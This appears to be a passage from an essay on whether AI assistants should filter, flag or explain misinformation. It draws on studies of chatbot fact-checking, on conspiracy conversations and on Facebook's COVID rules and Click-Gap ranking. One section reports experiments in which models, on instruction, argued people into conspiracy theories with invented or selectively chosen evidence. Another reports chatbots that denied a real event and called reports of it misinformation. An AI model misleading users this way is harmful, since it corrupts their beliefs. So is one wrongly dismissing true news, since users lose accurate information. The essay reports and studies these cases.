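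The newer study also differed in requiring participants to hold a conversation with the chatbot, and it had no group that rated the headlines twice without doing so. Being asked twice might change some ratings, but it wouldn't explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after another. GPT-5.1 also had an easier task than it would with a new rumour, because the false headlines came from fact-checking websites and the researchers had told it to cite such sites where possible.

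People already ask for AI fact-checks in large numbers. *@Grok Is This True?* counts about 1.67 million English-language requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) later found that, on 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

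If professionals disagree this often, a verdict of "false" with no explanation hides a judgment that another competent person might dispute. Flags are easier to defend when they come with reasons. The source matters too. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

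### Answering people's reasons for believing conspiracy theories

The most detailed evidence about informing comes from conversations between AI models and people who believe conspiracy theories. In two experiments published in 2024, such conversations reduced belief by an unusually large 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI model that responded to their particular reasons, and rated their confidence again.

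In the first new experiment, with 1,290 participants, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

- Telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them gave a reduction of 11.6 points.
- Roughly halving the length of its replies gave 13.8 points.
- Warning participants that it would try to change their minds gave 9.1 points.
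- Forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned argument gave only 3.8 points.

Only the last change made a clear difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so informing might still be somewhat better or worse than persuading. But a developer doesn't have to choose between an assistant that changes false beliefs and one that just gives people relevant facts.

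The version without evidence also helps assess the proposal that an assistant withhold misleading evidence and just state the correct conclusion. In that version, the model still told participants that their theory was false, but it moved them only about 35% as far as the standard conversation did. In the burglary example, an unexplained figure had to move jurors more than 43% of the way to beat an explanation that moved them 80%. If the ratio from this experiment held there, the unexplained figure would move them only 28% of the way. The comparison is rough because the reply that omits the vaccine count still offers the safety studies as a reason.

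The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and had 903 participants. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. The message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Even the full conversation didn't convince most people that their theory was false. Among those who had started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it.

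Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But belief still fell by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. An assistant that informs people by explaining can evidently persuade those who wouldn't simply take its word. These figures may leave out the most distrustful people, though, because every participant had agreed to talk to an AI in an online study.

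*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations about new conspiracy theories, where a model has less counterevidence to draw on than it does for old ones. The two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 participants, took place in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than an unrelated chat did. They reduced it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did, so the list alone reduced belief by only about one point.

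A single message did much better than that in the *Just the Facts* experiments, perhaps because it addressed the participant's own reasons. The studies dealt with different theories, so this reason is tentative. If it is right, a stock disclaimer under the vaccine count may achieve much less than an explanation that starts from what the user thinks the count shows.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also looked for effects on other beliefs. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, they asked participants about a second one. Those who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk conversations had no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan, but participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month afterwards. The spillovers they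 found from informing were helpful, but they don't show whether people's beliefs about the original event stayed changed.

Nearly all the theories in this research were probably false, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the same conversations would talk people out of true beliefs. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) covers both true and false political statements. People who received personalised AI replies moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer on average, compared with 0.1 points for people who didn't. Belief in some true statements could still have fallen while the average improved.

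### Using the same method to spread false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could also argue people into conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

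People apparently respond to what looks like relevant evidence, whether or not it is true, and can't check it during the conversation. So a user's change of mind isn't evidence that the explanation was sound. The argument for informing still holds when the assistant is reliable, but it depends heavily on that reliability.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while conversations arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. The remaining conversations still raised belief, because a model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context.

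Like a conspiracy theory built from accurate facts, the reply that omits the vaccine count selects true statements to lead the user to a conclusion. The reply's conclusion is true and a conspiracy theory's usually isn't, but an auditor who checked each sentence separately would approve both. To inform users, an assistant therefore has to include the context that would change what a fact seems to prove, even when that context makes the developer's preferred conclusion look less certain.

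The fourth experiment tested newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. When the researchers told them to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This suggests that developers can train a capable model to resist instructions to mislead people, but that not all have.

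False beliefs from these conversations were easy to correct straight away. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is some reason to prefer a visible explanation, which another adviser can correct, to a hidden filter. But corrections outside a laboratory may come much later, or from people the user doesn't trust.

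### Comparing the three approaches

| Intervention | Sample | Effect on false beliefs | Effect on true beliefs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering: no reshared posts (Guess and colleagues) | Consenting US Facebook users | No detectable change in beliefs or opinions | News knowledge fell | Three months of filtering |
| Flagging: ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checks (DeVerna and colleagues) | 2,159 | Belief rose 9 percentage points when the model was unsure | Belief fell 13 percentage points when the model called them false | Immediate |
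| Flagging with discussion: GPT-5.1 (He and colleagues) | 705 | Trust fell about 0.8 on a 5-point scale after correct verdicts | Trust rose about 1.0 after correct verdicts and fell about 1.0 after wrong ones | Immediate |
| Informing: conversations about conspiracy theories (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | 2,193 | Belief fell 10.9 and 14.6 points out of 100 | Not measured | Immediate |
| Informing: conversations about recent events (Costello, Rabb and colleagues) | 472 and 1,042 | Belief fell 7.0 and 7.5 points out of 100 | Trust in the official account rose 5 points for the Kirk killing, with no clear change for the Trump attack | Immediate, with mixed effects on other beliefs one to two months later |

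These results don't show that informing works better than filtering. The Facebook experiment removed posts whether or not they were true, while the conversations targeted a single belief. A fall of 11 points in confidence is also not the same as 11% fewer people believing a headline. The people in the conversations already believed a theory, so they had more room to change than people shown random headlines, many of whom would have doubted the false ones anyway.

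Neither these experiments nor the drug facts box trials directly compared filtering with informing. A direct test could randomly assign people who ask for the vaccine count to one of three replies: one that leaves it out, one that gives it with a short warning, and one that compares it with the number of deaths expected without the vaccine. The researchers would record how many people then looked for the figure elsewhere. A month later, they would ask about the vaccine again and check for spillovers. They should also include a vaccine, invented if necessary, whose count really is a warning sign, because otherwise a reply that reassured everyone would seem to work perfectly.

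## Reversed misinformation judgments and the fallibility of interferers

The researchers in these experiments knew which claims were false. Interferers outside a laboratory often have to decide while the evidence is still coming in, and some of their decisions look much worse a few months later.

### Facebook and the "man-made" claim

Early in the pandemic, Facebook left theories about the origin of COVID-19 on its site and relied on fact-checkers to rebut them. Its reason, given in *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020), was that such theories don't directly result in physical harm, unlike false cures, which Facebook removed. On February 8, 2021, an addition to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) announced that Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and others and would now remove more "debunked claims",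 including that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines cause autism. On May 26, Facebook stopped removing the man-made claim because of "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus.

The day after Facebook introduced the rule, a WHO team finishing its work in Wuhan called a laboratory leak very unlikely. But *WHO Probe Into Origin Of COVID-19 Raises More Questions Than Answers* (Feng, 2021) reported that the team still didn't know how the virus had reached people, and that it was unclear who had chosen the sites the team visited. A week earlier, the US Secretary of State had complained that China was holding back information. In January, the State Department had claimed that several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, fell ill in autumn 2019.

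By late May, scientists had written to the journal *Science* asking for a fuller investigation, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that three of the institute's staff sought hospital care in mid-November 2019. The New Republic's *The Case Against the Covid-19 Lab Leak Theory* argued that this report weakened the case for a leak, because it reduced the number of sick researchers from "several" to three and placed their illness at the start of the flu season.

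If that is right, the evidence hardly changed between February and May, but many more respectable people were saying the question was open. Associated Press (2021) also described rising worldwide pressure for an investigation. Facebook may have been responding to that pressure, but it already had good reason for doubt in February, when WHO's own investigators said they didn't know where the virus came from.

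### What investigators think now

A virus can leak from a laboratory without being man-made, for example if a researcher catches a natural virus from a bat sample. Scientists can also adapt a virus by repeatedly infecting animals or cells with it, without editing its genes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, reported the agencies' views on each possibility.

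| Claim about the virus | US agencies' assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Someone developed it as a biological weapon | All reject this |
| Scientists engineered its genes | Almost all reject this |
| Scientists adapted it in a laboratory | Most reject this, and some can't tell |
| The first infection came from a laboratory incident | All find this plausible, but they disagree on whether it is likely |

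In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, judged that COVID-19 likely came from a laboratory. CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) reported that the agency had low confidence in this judgment and no new intelligence behind it. The FBI and the Department of Energy already favoured a laboratory origin. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural one, according to a memo that the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit and described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Political appointees have sounded more certain. In June 2026 the intelligence director's office referred to "the virus' lab-leak origins" as a fact, although Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*,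 noted that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion.

Scientists lean much more strongly towards an animal origin. In WHO (2025), 27 experts concluded that the weight of evidence suggests the virus spread from animals to people. WHO still keeps every hypothesis open, because China hasn't shared early genetic sequences or details of the laboratories' work. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) explains that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market, where a later study found the virus in the same area as animals that could carry it. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The dispute continued in November 2026, when the director of the National Institutes of Health suggested that a journal retract an influential 2020 paper arguing for a natural origin, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited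 claim* (2026).

The claim that Facebook removed has not proved true, and taken literally it is one of the least supported versions of the laboratory theory. A better criticism of Facebook is that nobody knew enough in February 2021 to call the claim debunked. As Joshi argues, blocking evidence against a belief takes more justification than holding the belief. Someone who thought a natural origin was 90% likely could reasonably believe in it. But a platform that removed claims whenever it was 90% confident they were false would remove a true one about one time in ten.

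The rule's wording was also a problem, because a post saying "it came out of the lab" doesn't specify whether anyone made the virus, and a hurried moderator could remove it as a version of the man-made claim. The rule was also hard to reconcile with Facebook's standard for removing posts. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* explains that the company, formerly Facebook, removed claims that health authorities considered both false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. Facebook had said in 2020 that origin theories did not directly cause such harm.

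### Early advice against masks

In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks. He said masks didn't effectively protect ordinary people from the virus, and that health workers would be at risk if they couldn't get enough. In April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings for the public, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

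The Surgeon General was giving advice, not removing posts, and one reason for it, protecting the mask supply for hospitals, had nothing to do with improving people's beliefs. But an interferer that relies on official advice to filter content also adopts its mistakes. A platform that removed whatever contradicted the health authorities would have removed posts recommending masks in March and posts opposing them in May.

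Researchers still dispute how much cloth masks protected the public, so this reversal doesn't show that the original advice was entirely false either. Officials would have had less to retract in April if they had said that they didn't know how well masks worked for the public and that nurses needed them more.

### Chatbots that denied a real event

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that "social media misinformation" could explain the confusion, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that such claims came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, as Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with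 breaking news*.

The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, but this doesn't fully explain the mistake. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the capture, it answered correctly because it searched the web this time. Perplexity's spokesman told WIRED that its system had marked the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on it. A step meant to handle suspicious questions may therefore have contributed to the false answer.

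Nobody intended these denials, so they don't count as paternalism on Jackson's tightened definition. But they had the same effect on users as wrongly flagging a true report as probable misinformation. An assistant that filtered news could make the same mistake without showing users the claim it had rejected.

Research on AI fact-checking has found similar weaknesses. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports that, in tests of its detection system, one model was too suspicious of unusual but genuine events and in one case treated February 29, 2024 as a date that didn't exist. Another took a lack of news reports as evidence that an event hadn't happened. *CANDY* (2025), a test of how well models check Chinese misinformation, found that only one model consistently mentioned when its knowledge ended. A user who knows that an assistant's information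 stops in September 2024 has a reason to check the news.

### How many withheld claims are true

Even an accurate filter can withhold many true claims. Suppose a filter catches 90% of false claims and wrongly withholds 5% of true ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims.

| | 10% of claims are false | 50% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims withheld | 90 of 100 | 450 of 500 |
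| True claims withheld | 45 of 900 | 25 of 500 |
| Share of withheld claims that are true | 33% | 5% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns, but when few claims are false, even a small error rate on the many true claims produces a lot of mistakes. If only 1% of the claims were false, about 85% of the withheld claims would be true. A developer that applies a filter to everything an assistant reads should therefore expect a much higher share of the withheld claims to be true than one that applies it to viral rumours.

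In the first column, the filter still makes what users see more accurate, reducing the share of false claims from 10% to about 1.2% (10 of the remaining 865). It removes two false claims for every true one, which could be worthwhile if the claims matter equally. But a filter that tends to flag reports of unusual events will tend to withhold the most surprising truths, and users may need those more than routine news.

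The vaccine count is true, so an assistant that withholds it risks a different kind of mistake, keeping it from someone who would have understood it. By the same arithmetic, if one in ten users would misread the count and an assistant predicted which ones with the accuracy in the table, a third of the people it kept the count from would have read it correctly.

### Why a filter can hide its own mistakes

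In the first column of the table, the filter lets 10 false claims through and withholds 45 true ones. Users can complain about the false claims because they see them, but they don't know about the missing true ones. A developer that responded to complaints might tighten the filter until it caught 95% of false claims and withheld 10% of true ones. The number of false claims let through would fall from 10 to 5, while the number of true claims withheld would rise from 45 to 90. The developer would see an improvement even though total mistakes had risen from 55 to 95.

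A filter can also stop people from finding the evidence that would correct it, because they are less likely to investigate a possibility they never hear about. Facebook's rule didn't have this effect, since journalists, officials and scientists could discuss the origin of the virus elsewhere. WIRED had other sources of news, so it knew ChatGPT was wrong, but someone who relied on ChatGPT alone might have believed the denial.

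Flagging hides mistakes less completely because the claim remains available, but many people don't look at it. Facebook reported in April 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw its warning labels didn't go on to view the content. It presented this as a success, though it didn't say how many would have viewed the content without a label. If a label was wrong, few of these people could have noticed.

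### One model's error and many people's errors

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different doctor about the same true claim, and each doctor has a 5% chance of wrongly dismissing it. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 50 people will get a wrong answer. If all 1,000 instead ask one AI model with the same 5% error rate, and it answers everyone alike, the expected number of wrong answers is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that everybody gets a wrong answer and a 95% chance that nobody does.

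This makes second opinions less useful. Two independent doctors would both dismiss the claim only 0.25% of the time, but asking the same model twice may just repeat the mistake. Wrong answers from doctors are also easier to discover, because a patient who got one will probably know people who got a better one.

Facebook's fact-checking had the same feature on a large scale. Rosen reports that in April 2020 the company put about 50 million warning labels on posts, based on about 7,500 articles by fact-checkers. Each article led to roughly 6,700 labels on average, so an error in one could have led to wrong labels on thousands of posts.

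Asking another model helps if the models make different mistakes, as they did about Maduro. But models trained around the same time can lack the same facts. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists six models from six companies whose built-in knowledge didn't include the Myanmar junta's July 2025 decision to end its state of emergency.

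People's mistakes aren't always independent either. Doctors who followed the official advice on masks in March 2020 would mostly have told their patients the same thing. A model's mistake can also be quicker to fix, since a developer can correct the model for everyone at once, while a thousand doctors have to learn of the correction separately. But correcting the model doesn't help users who already got the wrong answer and don't ask again. Facebook notified people who had interacted with COVID-19 misinformation it later removed, and an assistant could send similar notices to people it had misinformed.

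### What reversals show about the rate of error

These cases show that interferers make mistakes, but not how often. People remember the man-made claim because Facebook reversed its decision about it. They have less reason to remember correct decisions, such as removing the claim that vaccines cause autism, so a list of famous reversals makes interferers look less reliable than they are. But a true claim that a filter successfully hides may never become famous, which makes interferers look more reliable than they are. We can't tell from the remembered cases which effect is larger.

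A defender of filtering can also fairly reply that people make mistakes without a filter, and the burden-of-proof condition already requires a comparison with the alternatives. Suppose, as in the earlier example about headlines, that people believe 60% of the true claims they see and 30% of the false ones. When 10% of claims are false, the filter in the table prevents 90 × 0.3 = 27 false beliefs and 45 × 0.6 = 27 true ones, so it has no net benefit if all the beliefs matter equally. When half the claims are false, it prevents 135 false beliefs and only 15 true ones, which is a large improvement.

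The defender's reply therefore works where false claims are common and people often believe them, but it doesn't show that filtering is better than explaining. Facebook could have left up posts about a man-made virus and added a note saying that most scientists favoured a natural origin and that investigators lacked important data. That note would still have been accurate in May.

To settle the comparison, a developer would need to record its decisions before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each claim, the record should include the exact wording, the date, the evidence, how confident the developer was that the claim was false, and what the developer did. It should also cover claims the developer considered and left alone. Independent reviewers could later check a random sample without knowing what the filter had done. A sample of 400 withheld claims would usually be enough to estimate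 the share that were true to within about five percentage points. Appeals from users can't replace this sample, because users appeal only against decisions they know about.

Some claims, like those about the origin of COVID-19, would remain unresolved for years. Reviewers should count these separately and ask whether the developer's confidence was reasonable at the time. For the claims they could resolve, they could check whether the developer's confidence matched the results. If the developer had been 90% sure that each of 100 claims was false, about 90 of them should have turned out to be false.

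The record would measure the filter's mistakes but not what users would have believed without it. To measure that, the developer would need a randomised test like the one outlined for the vaccine count, with an extra group of users who see the claims unfiltered. Facebook announced its rule publicly and gave the date it withdrew it, so outsiders can study what went wrong. If an assistant learns in training to leave something out, there may be no such record unless the developer keeps one.

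## Search rankings and recommender feeds

An assistant that leaves out the vaccine count withholds a number the user asked for. Someone who opens Facebook, by contrast, hasn't asked a question, and the company has to put the posts in some order. Any order makes people more likely to see some posts than others. To call a change in ranking an interference with their inquiry, we need a baseline, an order that would not have interfered.

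### Possible baselines

Suppose a woman follows three accounts. A friend posts forty times a day, a health authority posted a vaccine safety review on Monday, and a third posts alarming rumours that she keeps clicking on and regrets reading. In date order, the friend's posts fill the top of her feed. If the platform ranks posts by what she is likely to click on, the rumours come first. If she thought about what she wanted from the feed, she might put the safety review first. Moving the rumours down interferes with her inquiry if the baseline is the click-based feed. If the baseline is the feed she would choose on reflection, moving them down only brings her feed closer to that choice.

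Date order is simple, and researchers often measure other rankings against it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), for example, counts a type of post as amplified on X if it appears more often in the ranked feed than in the date-order feed. This comparison is imperfect because the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Platforms don't necessarily owe users date order just because it is a convenient baseline for researchers. Date order favours whoever posts most often and would make a search engine almost useless.

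What users click on can differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which favours posts that people are likely to react to, showed users more emotionally charged and hostile posts than date order did. Overall, users only slightly preferred the posts it showed them. But ranking posts by what users said they wanted might have shown them more material that reinforced their existing beliefs, so a veritist could object to that too.

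Clicks seem to be a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection, which some experiments come closer to measuring. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement-based feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, attributes the gap between what people say they want and what they do partly to platforms' financial incentives and partly to users' limited control over the ranking.

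However, a platform that appeals to what users would choose on reflection usually has to guess what that is, and it may guess in its own favour. If it assumes that reflective people care only about having accurate beliefs, no filter that makes their beliefs more accurate will count as interference. A developer could use the same assumption to defend leaving out the vaccine count.

A more modest baseline is what the platform has led its users to expect. If the platform says a tab shows the latest posts from people you follow, secretly moving some of them down interferes with your inquiry. A platform that openly mixes many signals in its feed promises much less, so adding one more signal is harder to object to. But this baseline can't show that the ranking was fair to begin with, since a platform could teach its users to expect very little.

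### How Click-Gap worked

In April 2019 Facebook began using a signal called Click-Gap to decide where posts appeared in its News Feed. Rosen and Lyons (2019), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, present it as part of the company's effort to make low-quality content less visible when it doesn't break the rules. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Facebook measured how many clicks a website received from Facebook.
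2. It compared them with a measure of the site's standing on the rest of the web.
3. If the clicks from Facebook were far out of proportion, it treated this as a sign of low quality.
4. It ranked posts that linked to the site lower in people's feeds.

The idea was that a site that does well only on Facebook may be exploiting the ranking without having earned a reputation elsewhere. Rosen and Lyons measured a site's standing by its place in the "web graph", where sites with many links to and from other sites are at the centre. Meta's *Links to Domains and Pages with High "Click-Gap"*, a later guideline, instead compares traffic from Facebook with traffic from the rest of the internet. The two measures could give different results for a site that many people visit from an email newsletter but few other sites link to.

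Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, describes the gap as the difference between two numbers of clicks, but the comparison presumably has to be proportional. If a national newspaper gets 5 million visits from Facebook and 4 million from elsewhere, while a hoax site gets 90,000 and 1,000, the difference is about eleven times larger for the newspaper. But the hoax site gets 90 visits from Facebook for each visit from elsewhere, compared with 1.25 for the newspaper.

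Click-Gap uses traffic as a proxy for quality and does not check whether an article is true. Donohue notes that it may favour mainstream news over small or independent publications. For example, a support group for people with a rare disease might publish careful advice that its members share almost entirely on Facebook. If its site gets 9,000 visits from Facebook and 300 from elsewhere, its ratio is 30, and Facebook might demote it along with the hoaxes. A well-known site that publishes false health claims but gets many visitors from search engines would not be demoted.

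It is unclear whether Meta still uses the Click-Gap signal. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) lists the Click-Gap guideline as removed in July 2025. The log includes a reason for several earlier removals, which is that Meta had stopped demoting the content, but no reason for this one.

### Paternalism without interference

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* that Click-Gap was paternalistic but justified. On the standard definition, which they take from Dworkin, a paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's good. They don't think Click-Gap interferes in this way. Users can still post what they like and follow whom they like. They also keep their autonomy, because on this account autonomous people have attitudes they would endorse on critical reflection. Most people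 want accurate beliefs, so they would endorse the beliefs they form when low-quality sites can't manipulate the feed. Such a light intervention won't change the mind of someone determined to reject vaccines.

Click-Gap restricts the publishers of low-quality content, but not for their own good, so the standard definition doesn't classify it as paternalism towards anyone. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the definition is wrong and support this with an example.

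Molly knows that her friend Ray has no smoke alarm and gets distracted when he cooks. If she suggested that he buy one, he would agree but never do it, and if she offered to buy him one, he would refuse. She buys him one anyway, expecting him to install it once he has it. Ray remains free to leave the alarm in its box, yet Molly seems to have acted paternalistically.

The example comes from the philosopher Shane Ryan, who in the original has a mother buy the alarm for her independent-minded son. Ryan's *Paternalism: An Analysis* (2015) argues that paternalism needn't interfere with anyone's autonomy. Rubel and colleagues adopt his definition and adapt it to beliefs, so that an act is epistemically paternalistic when it meets two conditions:

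- **Insensitivity:** the paternalist acts irrespective of what they believe the other person's wishes to be.
- **Expected epistemic improvement:** the paternalist acts just because they judge that the act might or will make the person epistemically better off.

Ryan's account of paternalism requires insensitivity to the person's wishes rather than the absence of consent. He imagines a Victorian wife who has absorbed the sexist norms of her time and wants her husband to make her decisions. The husband treats her paternalistically even though she consents. The improvement condition requires only a judgment that the act will bring an improvement, so Molly's gift of an alarm to Ray would still have been paternalistic if it had made him careless and led to a fire.

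Rubel and colleagues think Click-Gap meets both conditions. They infer Facebook's motive from a statement by the head of the News Feed, who said technology companies and teachers were among those responsible for fighting misinformation. They also think Facebook wouldn't have switched Click-Gap off for users who objected, just as a teacher doesn't drop a lesson because the pupils dislike it.

They justify the policy by asking whether those affected could reasonably endorse it. They argue that users lose nothing important, publishers can promote their ideas in other ways, and false claims about vaccines make people ill. They conclude that everyone affected could endorse Click-Gap and that platforms should adopt such policies routinely. However, their evidence that these policies work is indirect, because the fall they cite of about 75% in the sharing of fake news followed a different policy,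 Facebook's 2016 ban on fake news in advertisements.

### Whose decision the ranking is

Donohue denies that Click-Gap is paternalistic and thinks Ryan's definition is far too broad. Her counterexample is a driver who stops at a red light just because a pedestrian will be better off not being hit. The driver would stop regardless of what the pedestrian wanted. Stopping meets both of Ryan's conditions for ordinary paternalism, but it doesn't seem paternalistic. We can construct a similar case about beliefs, in which an encyclopedia editor corrects a wrong date to make readers better informed and doesn't care whether they preferred the old one.

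Donohue also doubts that Click-Gap fits the definition, which requires a company to act *just because* users will be better informed. Meta probably wanted to make money too. The company also didn't ignore users' wishes altogether. Ingram and Collins (2019), in *Facebook's battle against disinformation adds a new weapon*, quote Lyons as saying that the signal would help fight content "that people don't want to see".

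But Facebook could consider what most users wanted and still ignore what a particular user wanted. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) distinguishes demotions that apply to everyone from personalised ones for people who prefer not to see certain material. The Click-Gap guideline applied to everyone, including people who liked the demoted sites. Whether it meets the insensitivity condition depends on whether that condition concerns users as a group or individually.

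Her main argument is that the charge of paternalism leads to bad moral advice. She imagines an ethics committee that tells a company Click-Gap is paternalistic because it aims to improve users' beliefs. The company could then avoid paternalism by adopting the same policy purely for profit, which is absurd, since we want companies to care more about their users. This is a good reason not to condemn a policy just because it is paternalistic. But as with refusals, the company's motive determines what it has to show, and it would have a worse justification for the same demotion if its motive were profit.

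For Donohue, the real moral concern is whether someone has taken over a decision that belongs to another person. A mother may make her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but she normally shouldn't dictate its colour, even if she thinks a particular colour is best for him. In both cases she acts for his own good and ignores his wishes, but only the colour is his decision.

Donohue argues that the order of a feed belongs partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society. Society has a share because around seven in ten American adults used Facebook in 2021, so its ranking could influence what a whole society believes. Users have a share because they depend on the site to reach friends and businesses, and because their contributions made it successful. But she thinks no arrangement of the feed is a moral baseline, so users aren't entitled to keep the one they had before an update.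 She is also sceptical of a strict right to opt out, partly because opting out could defeat a policy meant to reduce misinformation for everyone. She concludes that users have no complaint against Facebook's Click-Gap update itself, but can complain about how little say they get in the ranking as a whole.

### Testing the two accounts

Dropping the interference condition makes it harder to distinguish informing people from keeping information from them. Suppose a user wants only the vaccine count, and an assistant gives it but adds how many deaths would have happened anyway. If the developer requires that addition only to improve users' beliefs, regardless of what they want, it meets Ryan's conditions as fully as hiding the count does. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition separates the two cases, because only hiding the count significantly limits the user's inquiry. His definition can also cover Click-Gap.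 A member of the support group who relies on the feed for the site's advice could visit the site directly, but she may not notice that its posts have stopped appearing.

Donohue also objects that, on Rubel and colleagues' view of autonomy, someone could support your autonomy by ensuring that you heard only true claims, although this would take away decisions that should be yours. The vaccine count raises a similar problem. It is true but misleads some people, so a developer could argue that anyone who wants accurate beliefs would endorse not seeing it.

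The test of reasonable endorsement is more useful, but Rubel and colleagues apply it only to users and to publishers of low-quality content. An honest publisher that Facebook mistakes for a bad one can object that it did nothing wrong. The objection is reasonable if Facebook could easily correct the mistake, for instance by letting publishers appeal and having somebody read the site. With a quick and fair appeal, the support group might accept a small risk of demotion in return for fewer medical hoaxes in its members' feeds.

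Donohue's account explains why leaving out the vaccine count seems worse than Click-Gap. The user who asks for the count has decided what they want to know, and that decision is theirs to make. No single user has as strong a claim over the order of a feed. Her account is less helpful for judging a particular update. If the ranking belongs partly to users and Facebook changed it without them, they seem to have grounds for complaint. Donohue can reply that users had no more say in the old ranking. But that would also be true of an update that demoted accurate news, so we also need to ask what an update does to people, as Rubel and colleagues do.

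### AI answers in search

When a search engine demotes a page from third place to thirtieth, a persistent reader can still find it, but an AI system that writes one answer from the top five results will no longer use it. A proxy like Click-Gap would therefore have a much larger effect if a developer used it to choose an assistant's sources.

Search results, unlike a feed, can be judged against the user's query, but a two-word query such as "vaccine deaths" reveals little about what the user wants to know. A ranked list can serve people with different questions by including a safety review, the official count of deaths and an article on how to interpret that count. A single answer has to address one of those questions or cover several.

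In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear above many of its search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

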